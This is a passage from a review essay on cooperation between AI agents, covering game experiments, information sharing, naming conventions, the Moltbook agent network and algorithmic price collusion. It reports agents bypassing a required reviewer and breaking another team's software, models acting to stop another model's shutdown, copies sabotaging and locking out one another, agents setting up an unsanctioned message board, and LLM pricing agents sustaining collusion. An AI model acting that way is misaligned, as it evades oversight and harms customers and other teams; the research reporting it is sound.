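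The source of the score made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such scores as meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues point out that people are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

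This makes cooperation between separately built systems easier to start and easier to exploit. A purchasing agent that announces "we are 95% similar" might get help from a haulier's agent even if the two have nothing relevant in common. GPT-5.4 mini could profit from such a claim, since it defected in the experiment however high the similarity score was. Similarity also increased cooperation much less when there were more than two players.

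### Whether better reasoning reduces cooperation

Two 2025 papers, one by Li and Shirado and the other by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that models with stronger reasoning were less cooperative in social dilemmas. This trend would be worrying because developers are working hard to improve reasoning. *CoopEval* found a slightly different pattern, in which newer models defected in single meetings whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train nearly all models on written reasoning, so even those that answer immediately have learned the argument for defecting.

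Reasoning made little difference to how well Gemini 3 Flash did when cooperation could benefit it. The model's two versions provide the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the model reasons before answering. Under repetition, it earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. Under mediation, it earned 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it.

Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed incentives more closely than ordinary chat models did. The reasoning models withheld help when nobody could return it and helped when a good reputation would benefit them later. Chat models often helped even when doing so left them worse off, though two of them never helped when there was no gossip. In the similarity experiment, more reasoning effort also brought models closer to the theory's recommendation, which is to cooperate when scores are high.

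Better reasoning therefore probably reduces only the help that doesn't benefit the helper. If so, whether firms judge their agents on a single delivery or on years of trade will matter more as models improve. Most of the experiments used developers' cheaper models or low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may behave differently.

### What the games leave out

These experiments use matrix games, which list the payoffs for every combination of choices. The haulier's agent has no such list, so it has to notice that the wholesaler would want to know about the bridge before it can decide whether to mention it. In most of these games, the players also couldn't talk freely or look for another partner. Helping usually reduced the helper's immediate payoff, but sharing information often doesn't.

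The instructions are also unusual in telling the model to maximise its points, which discourages it from being helpful for its own sake. A working agent is guided by its owner's task and its developer's training, and neither necessarily leads it to treat another firm's agent as an opponent. The score of 0.072 for single meetings may therefore underestimate how much such agents would help. But an owner who tells an agent to get the lowest possible price has given it much the same instruction as the experimenters did.

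Models may also be repeating what they have read. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason the models did best at it. The researchers replaced the actions' names with neutral labels, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs.

The strategy experiments partly test whether models cooperate because they recognise a famous problem, since one of the prompts disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. With that prompt, aggressive strategies took over more often for all eight of the newer models, rising from 2% to 24% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1% to 14% for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max's strategies also varied much more than with the standard prompt, where all 25 of its strategies for a given attitude had nearly the same cooperation rate, as if it were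 giving a textbook answer. Some of these differences may come from the extra step of translating a negotiation back into the game, but the results suggest that part of the cooperation in these experiments depends on models recognising the problem.

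## Experiments on sharing information and forming conventions

In several recent experiments, agents lose almost nothing by sharing information. They therefore face no dilemma, so if they still withhold it, there must be some other reason.

### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Over 20 rounds, agents could ask each other for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. A public directory listed who held what. Messages were free and unlimited, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. Agents earned money only for their own tasks, so sending a piece did not affect the sender's earnings. But the researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

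The best policy is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A simple program following this policy averaged 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, and all ten agents in a group ran on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of perfect play, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although it is more capable than o3-mini.

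The models' rank in a popular chatbot ranking did not predict how well they did, but eight models are too few to rule out a link. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 models in economic games and found that size and capability only partly explained how they cooperated.

### Unwilling or unable

A group can fail because its agents don't send information or because they are bad at requesting and using it. To separate these problems, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the agents made the requests and software always answered truthfully.

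The researchers also tried two remedies. One was a protocol that spelled out the best policy in three steps. The other was a reward of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what an agent earned for a task. The table shows the number of tasks finished as a percentage of the number finished under perfect play.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Reward for sending |
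|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated but was not very competent. It did well when software requested the pieces of information and badly when it had to request them itself. By contrast, o3 could request and submit almost perfectly but did badly when all it had to do was send information. The small reward nearly tripled o3's score.

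The notes that agents wrote before acting fit this diagnosis. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining works especially badly among copies, because if every agent waits to receive something before sending anything, nothing is sent. An agent playing tit for tat avoids this deadlock because it starts by helping.

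The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Automating its requests should only have saved it work, yet its score fell from 50% to 17%. It still answered about three quarters of requests and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. But it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%. Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini as uncooperative, but the many automatic requests may have distracted it.

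GPT-5-mini also doesn't fit either category well. It could ask and submit well, so its problem seemed to be unwillingness, but the protocol helped it more than the reward did. Perhaps it did not interpret "cooperate" as sending every piece another agent requested. If so, some apparent unwillingness is a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction can fix.

### Help that nobody asks for

The agents in that experiment could look up who had the information they needed. But the wholesaler's agent can't ask about a closure it doesn't know about, so the haulier's agent has to tell it without being asked.

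Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups share information. Suppose four agents are choosing between two depots. All four know the same two facts in favour of depot A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of depot B. Each agent prefers A because it knows two facts for A and only one for B, but together they know four facts for B and only two for A.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of this kind on groups of four agents running on the same Claude model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups' errors came from failing to share the facts or take them into account.

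Agents sometimes volunteer help. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared workspace, with no joint reward. One agent's task required a change to a file that only the other could edit. The helper's own task never depended on the other agent, so it had no favour to expect in return. The rules required such changes to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable for most of the experiment.

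The second agent made the change in 47% of tasks. The share ranged from 29% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to about 70% for GPT-6-Luna, with models from DeepSeek and Google in between. In just over half of these cases, the helper responded to a message addressed only to the reviewer. Both agents always ran on the same model, but the pattern appeared in models from four developers.

In follow-up tests, GPT-6-Luna helped less often when it had fewer turns to finish its own work. It helped in 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns, 43% when it had eight, and never when it had four. Four turns were usually enough to help, since it did so 87% of the time when the researchers told it to. Telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required also stopped the help completely. The help therefore looks like a trained habit that other demands easily override.

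The help was not always welcome either. It bypassed a review that protected other people's work. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, although a safe alternative existed. About 44% of favours in those tasks caused this damage, but almost none of Claude's did.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that leading models sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, though nobody had told them to. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling solidarity.

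### Agreeing on a name

AI systems that are willing to cooperate also have to understand each other. Even if they share a human language, they may need conventions for things that have no agreed name.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game to study how conventions form. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each picked one of ten letters as a name. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see what had happened in their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a population.

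Whole populations nevertheless settled on a single name. Three of the four models tested did so by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name. In a simpler game with two names, Llama 3.1 agents kept their name after a match 99% of the time and switched to their partner's after a mismatch 97% of the time. So when one name gets slightly ahead by chance, agents using it match more often and more of the others switch to it, until the whole population uses it.

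Alongside chance, a bias also influenced the agents' choices. Llama 3.1 agents chose the letters Q and M about equally often at first, but they favoured M by their third interaction because of how they responded to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q without success went back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had tried Q and then M without success went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested only a single agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

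Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on one name and added agents that always used the other. A large enough group of these agents converted everyone else. Where such agents were needed, the share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on Q switched to M without any such agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

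These shared names may not be conventions, since a convention by definition could have turned out otherwise. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who used choice probabilities measured from language models to simulate larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The agents may therefore only be revealing a preference built into the model they share.

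### Whether a shared forum improves joint work

In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 copies of one model look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave the copies a shared forum and told them to review each other's findings. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The forum group used about four times as much computation, measured in tokens (small chunks of text) produced, but still found more flaws per million tokens, roughly ten against three. But about half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the core directories, where the separate agents had not looked. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when counting only flaws in the core code.

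The forum group may therefore have done better mostly because its agents could choose where to search. They used this freedom well, building tools for themselves and specialising in different kinds of flaw. Still, the forum group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, whose parts have to fit together. Agents running on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted and never made it into the game. Two newer models mostly avoided conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. Only agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still combined most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference,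 and all the games were bad.

Talking doesn't solve this problem by itself. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same software, working on separate copies while exchanging messages. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. They also ignored what their partners told them and broke promises. A few pairs divided the work sensibly without being told to, usually by making commitments specific enough for both agents to confirm.

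Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which creates a further problem. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate, one group submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents could also cooperate at others' expense. Those running competing shops matched each other's prices even after Anthropic removed their private channel.

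Copies of the same model still came into conflict when their goals clashed. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies took each other's interference for deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other's work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy locked the others out or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others.

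### Models from different developers

Differences between models could make coordination harder, but they also give the models more to learn from each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw half the squares and had to agree on every move, with no prescribed message format. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even when the single agent also had to combine two half-maps.

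In one failed attempt, two copies of Grok 3 described squares with pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The mismatch wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both systems. When Davidson and colleagues paired different models, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. Strong models tended to begin by defining their coordinates, and a weaker model did much better when a strong one opened the conversation before it took over.

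Teams of different models coordinated less well than teams of copies of one model in Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues' *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026). Three agents explored a simulated world in which some tasks required them to act simultaneously or in quick succession. The researchers compared each of six mixed teams with the average score its three models had earned in teams of copies. All six scored below that baseline on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although most scored slightly above it on ordinary tasks.

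Unfamiliarity may not be the main reason. If a task needs all three agents, the weakest can hold back the whole team, so a mixed team could fall below its members' average even if they understood each other perfectly. The biggest loss, 6.9 points, was in a team made up entirely of Google models, so sharing a developer did not guarantee success.

*AgentFugue* (2026) found the opposite effect when agents shared notes on difficult questions. The experiment started with a Qwen model and added models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot one at a time. Every model did better than it had alone, and the weaker ones gained most. The mixed teams used the shared notes several times as much as similar-sized teams of copies of one model, apparently because the notes contained more that was new to them.

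These results are compatible because agents that must act at the same moment benefit from having the same habits, while agents looking for ideas benefit from having different ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits this explanation. In debates among mixed teams, models from the same family agreed with each other more than models from different families did. The haulier and the wholesaler are closer to the agents looking for ideas, since each has information that the other lacks.

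Different models can also settle on shared words. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models learn and invent Korean words, groups that mixed four models formed new names about as reliably as groups made up of copies of the strongest of the four. The standard was low, though, because a name counted if just two agents used it.

### The channel and the task

Automating one side of an exchange separates an agent's willingness to cooperate from its ability to do so, and comparing teams of different models with teams of copies gives a rough idea of what a shared model contributes. But in nearly all these experiments, the researchers had already given the agents a way to communicate and a task that made communication useful. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, two agents with different computer set-ups worked out together how to download research papers, in an exchange the researchers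 had arranged to see whether the agents could share what they knew.

Agents helped each other and coordinated much less when researchers removed their shared channel. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the rate of favours fell from 86% to 20%, and agents stopped volunteering help. In the simulated world of Tessera and colleagues, the coordination score of a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when they could no longer send messages. Neither experiment tested whether agents would create their own channel, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they set up an unsanctioned message board.

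The tasks also gave the agents much of their motive to cooperate. The naming game rewarded agents for matching, and Yadav and colleagues told theirs to maximise the group's revenue, an instruction no haulier would give its scheduling agent. The favours are the best evidence of help that the task did not motivate, but copies of one model did them for each other in a shared workspace. None of these experiments gave models from different developers unrelated tasks and an opportunity to help unasked. The haulier's agent is in that situation when it learns that the bridge will close.

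## Observation of deployed systems: a network of agents, pricing software and communication protocols

Agents with unrelated owners already interact outside the laboratory, on a social network built for them, in markets where software sets the prices, and over standard protocols that carry messages between companies. Unlike most of the experiments, these interactions involve separate owners, unscripted partners and sometimes real money. But researchers have far less control over them. They can't decide which agents interact or remove a communication channel to see what changes, and they rarely know which model an agent runs on or what its owner told it to do.

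### How agents come to post on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment and vote on each other's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), most of these agents work as personal assistants or coding tools and take part in Moltbook on the side.

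*Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent's owner runs OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on the owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. To join, the agent installs a text file of instructions and registers. A person then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. One instruction is to add an item to the checklist: if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, download another file from Moltbook and follow it.

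That second file contains instructions for the agent to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post, along with encouragement to "be the friend who shows up". Agents therefore visit because they are following a checklist on a timer, and Moltbook's operators can change what the whole population does by editing one file.

The agents have separate owners, but their designs are less independent. All the agents studied in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) run on OpenClaw. Outsiders don't know which language models most of them use. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude. Two agents that meet on Moltbook may well be the same model with different instructions.

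### Comments without conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Among authors whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads, whereas Reddit authors take part in roughly 30 to 40% of theirs. In 85.6% of threads, no comment received a reply. The first comment arrived after a median of 55 seconds, but a classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative link between about 65% of comments and what they responded to.

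Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions. The study compares this with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, although the Twitter figure is for mutual follows, which take less effort than answering a comment.

Reciprocity theory gives some reasons to expect this. Direct reciprocity needs a good chance that two parties will meet again, and most Moltbook agents soon stop posting and commenting. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% were last active more than two days before the 40 days ended. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), which covers the first 12 days, reports a median of only two and a half minutes between an account's first and last recorded action. An agent that returned a comment would often be writing to an account that no longer checked the site.

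Reputation could make up for short relationships, but Moltbook's reputation score, called karma, contains little information about conduct. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, so a bad contributor's score looks much like that of one nobody noticed. Karma was almost unrelated to how active an agent was, and the account with the most karma had written four posts.

Agents on Moltbook also gain little from reciprocating. A comment helps an agent far less than a warning about a closed bridge helps a wholesaler, and an agent that gets no reply can still do its main job just as well. Their low reciprocity is therefore weak evidence about what the same agents would do if they needed each other's help.

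### When the instructions changed

Moltbook's operators revised the instruction files several times, and archived copies let Zerhoudi and colleagues compare behaviour before and after each change.

| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February: visit every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first day | Actions on the first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
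| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| About 1 March: don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: answer replies to your own posts first | Threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. The files had long included advice to upvote good contributions and welcome newcomers, with little effect. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

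These comparisons have no control group, and some of the changes overlap. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, and relaxed its advice about following other agents. Posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000 a day. The fall in March may partly be the end of that surge, since posting stayed above its mid-February level. The first-day limits may have worked because the site refused further actions, in which case their effect is not evidence of how agents respond to instructions.

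The last row of the table bears most directly on reciprocity. Agents had no instruction to check their own posts for replies until March, when the new file made this the top priority. Authors were no more likely to take part after the change. Agents may have needed longer to respond, since the data cover only the first four days, or something other than the missing instruction may keep authors away.

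An owner who wants an agent to share useful news with other firms should still probably make this part of the agent's routine, although the cooperation would then be designed rather than emergent. A haulier's agent will probably mention a bridge closure if its routine includes the step "tell affected customers about closures", but may never do so if it has only read "be a good partner" in a background document.

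### Why the reciprocity figures differ

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, reported reciprocity of 0.197, or 19.7%, about six times the Passau figure. The two studies seem to use the same formula, which Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, write as

r = Σ a_ij a_ji / Σ a_ij,

where a_ij is 1 if agent i has ever responded to agent j and 0 otherwise. Each pair that has responded to each other adds two to the top of the fraction. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 18,855 such pairs among 1,151,825 links, and 2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825 is 3.3%. Holtz's 70,145 links connect 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs are mutual, and 2 × 6,899 / 70,145 is 19.7%.

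The difference must therefore come from the data. Holtz studied the first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents were active, while the Passau data include about 120,000. In a small population, a few very busy agents can reach a large share of the others. Holtz found that the median agent had responded to only one other agent, while a few had responded to many. If a busy agent comments on everybody's posts, any agent that happens to comment on one of its posts creates a mutual link, whether or not either is reciprocating.

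Measured reciprocity also depends on what counts as a response. Suppose agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and A replies to B's comment. Holtz counts this as mutual. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, so their data would show a mutual link only if A also commented on one of B's posts. They found reciprocity of about 1%. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, also counted only comments on posts and found 1.09%.

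Hou and Ji tested whether the mutual links could have arisen by chance. They shuffled the network at random, keeping fixed how many agents each agent responded to and heard from, and compared groups of three agents in the real and shuffled networks. Patterns with mutual links were rarer in the real network. Five days after Moltbook's launch, its agents apparently returned responses less often than would be expected by chance at the same level of activity.

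### Signs of structure and response

In *MoltNet*, by contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, especially if they had a lot of karma. This looks like a response to reward, but timing could also explain it. Price and colleagues found that accounts which joined early collected far more upvotes. If an agent's most popular post tends to come early because attention was easier to get then, most of its posts will come afterwards even if upvotes have no effect on it.

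Feng and colleagues also found agents objecting to spam. More than half of all posts in their data were automated messages for creating a digital token. In communities devoted to other subjects, 886 posts discussed these messages, and 305 of them were complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached. The complaints are some evidence that agents defend shared norms, but there were only 305 for roughly 600,000 messages, and they carried no penalty. Reciprocity in the same data was 2.9%.

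De Marzo and colleagues have the longest record, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments up to 6 October 2026. Many of its patterns resemble those of human sites. For example, a ten-hour-old post attracts comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct responses to the post. This is compatible with the Passau finding that 85.6% of threads were flat, because most threads are much smaller. Even large discussions rarely went deep, and they grew mainly through more direct responses to the post.

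Such resemblances don't show that agents are socialising. Holtz points out that non-social networks can also have a few very popular members and short chains of contacts. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise found prominent hubs, clustered neighbourhoods and low reciprocity in an early snapshot.

Moltbook's youth doesn't seem to explain the lack of conversation either. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create communities. Early Reddit had more exchanges in which people answered each other. On Moltbook, one agent typically commented on two others that never responded. Moltbook's communities also drifted away from the subjects in their names, while Reddit's stayed fairly stable. Reddit was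 growing, whereas De Marzo and colleagues report that the number of agents active on Moltbook each week has fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000.

### How much of it was people

Owners influence these agents in ways that outsiders can't fully see. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which an owner sets an agent's personality, beliefs and rules for posting. Some owners specify nearly everything, and others leave the agent a lot of freedom. People also got around the checks meant to keep humans out and ran large spam campaigns. In the first days, a security flaw let people post as any agent.

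Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post will make those intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take about one hour, scores 0.25. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six phenomena that made headlines, including a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, began with an agent in the autonomous group.

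Li's 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many agents people were steering. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting, and these typically acted several times within minutes. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, far too fast for a person. Li's method would therefore put an automated program that works in bursts in the human-influenced group. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown after the security flaw came to light, but Li's paper gives two incompatible accounts of which agents came back first. One is that irregular agents did, because their owners were paying attention, and the other is that regular agents did, because they needed no one to restart them.

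The number of independent owners is also uncertain. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered in the first days, though many of those agents never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found about 107,000 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with one agent each. That count may overstate the number of owners, because one person can open several X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

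A few operators can distort the measurements. In Li's data, four accounts that probably belonged to one person wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. Spam like this, scattered across thousands of strangers' posts, creates links that nobody returns, so it may have lowered the reciprocity figures considerably.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found that individual agents' writing became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like that of other agents. A minority stayed distinctive. In interviews and a survey, their owners tended to say that they valued novelty, supplied material from their own lives and interests, and changed it when the agent became repetitive. Intervening more often made no clear difference by itself. In communities with more distinctive agents, the other members' writing was also more varied, although the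 study can't show which caused which. Agents that all write alike have little to tell each other, so owners who supply personal material may give their agents a reason for exchange that they would otherwise lack.

Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI, which seems right. Moltbook shows that agents with nothing at stake need more than a channel, public identities and a reputation score to sustain exchange. It can't show how the same agents would behave without their owners.

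### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

If two competing shops both charge a high price, each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both lose if this starts a price war. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. For the sellers, this is cooperation in a repeated social dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

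Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can reach this outcome without exchanging messages. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices that both sellers had charged in the previous period. It kept a table with an estimate of how profitable each price would be in the long run after each combination of previous prices. With two sellers there are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

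new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α determines how fast each program learns, and δ determines the weight it gives future profit. At first the programs often chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

The programs' profits typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is what a monopolist controlling both sellers would earn. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices back to their earlier levels.

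The price war that follows an undercut can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns 10 a day at the high price. One undercuts and earns 15 that day, but then earns 6 and 8 on the next two days before profits return to 10. It gains 5 and then loses 6, so it ends up 1 worse off. This works like tit for tat, except that the sellers return to cooperation after the price war, so a single mistake doesn't lead to endless retaliation. Neither program had instructions to punish or forgive.

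### Objections to the pricing simulations

Learning took about 850,000 periods on average in one typical set-up, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day and about 19 months for one that changes it every minute. Firms could instead train their programs in simulated markets before using them, but separately trained programs may not collude with each other. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that programs that had learned to collude with their training partner returned to competitive prices when they met a different one. They had learned one partner's habits too closely, like the agents that invent a private code. Collusion survived better when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn, so firms that choose similar software may be more likely to collude.

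Prices also depend on how the programs learn. The programs in the original study learned only about the price they had just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices. Some high prices in simulations may therefore come from poor learning rather than successful reciprocity. The simulated markets are also unusually simple, with steady demand and few sellers. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number of sellers from two to three and then four, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.64 and then 0.56.

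Punishment may not be necessary to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller whose program learns well enough that sticking to any one price would not have earned it more. A rival that then picks the most profitable response to this program can push prices close to the monopoly level, even if the rival never reacts to anything the program does. High prices alone therefore don't prove that two sellers are rewarding and punishing each other.

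### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available by 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, such as those that began to change prices more often and respond to competitors faster.

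After a station apparently adopted the software, its profit margin rose by about 9% on average if it had competitors nearby, but not if it had none. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted it, which fits with the programs needing time to learn.

Stations without competitors are close to a control group, which most observational studies lack, and they make it less likely that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. Stations still chose when to adopt the software, though the researchers partly allowed for this by using adoption decisions across whole brands. The researchers also couldn't examine how the software worked. A program can make undercutting pointless without having learned anything, simply by matching a competitor's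 price within minutes. If both stations bought their software from the same supplier, they may have been running copies of one program.

The objection about learning time applies much less to language models, because they have already learned about price wars in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. They instructed the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 periods, the agents had settled on prices above the competitive level, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that a cheaper seller usually sells more.

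Both sellers in that market ran on the same model, so the result is less informative about firms that use different ones. In *CoopEval*, which mixed models from four developers, repeating the game raised prices much less than it raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Different models can therefore sustain some collusion without a contract, but less easily than they sustain ordinary cooperation.

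Pricing is the clearest case of deployed systems that may be responding to each other's cooperation and defection, but most people would want to prevent this kind of cooperation. Features such as frequent interaction and visible behaviour would help a haulier's agent and a wholesaler's agent exchange favours, but they also help two hauliers' agents keep prices high.

### What communication protocols supply

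Sellers can read each other's prices, but most forms of help require a message. Two standards now carry much of this communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a company's delivery calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to other agents.

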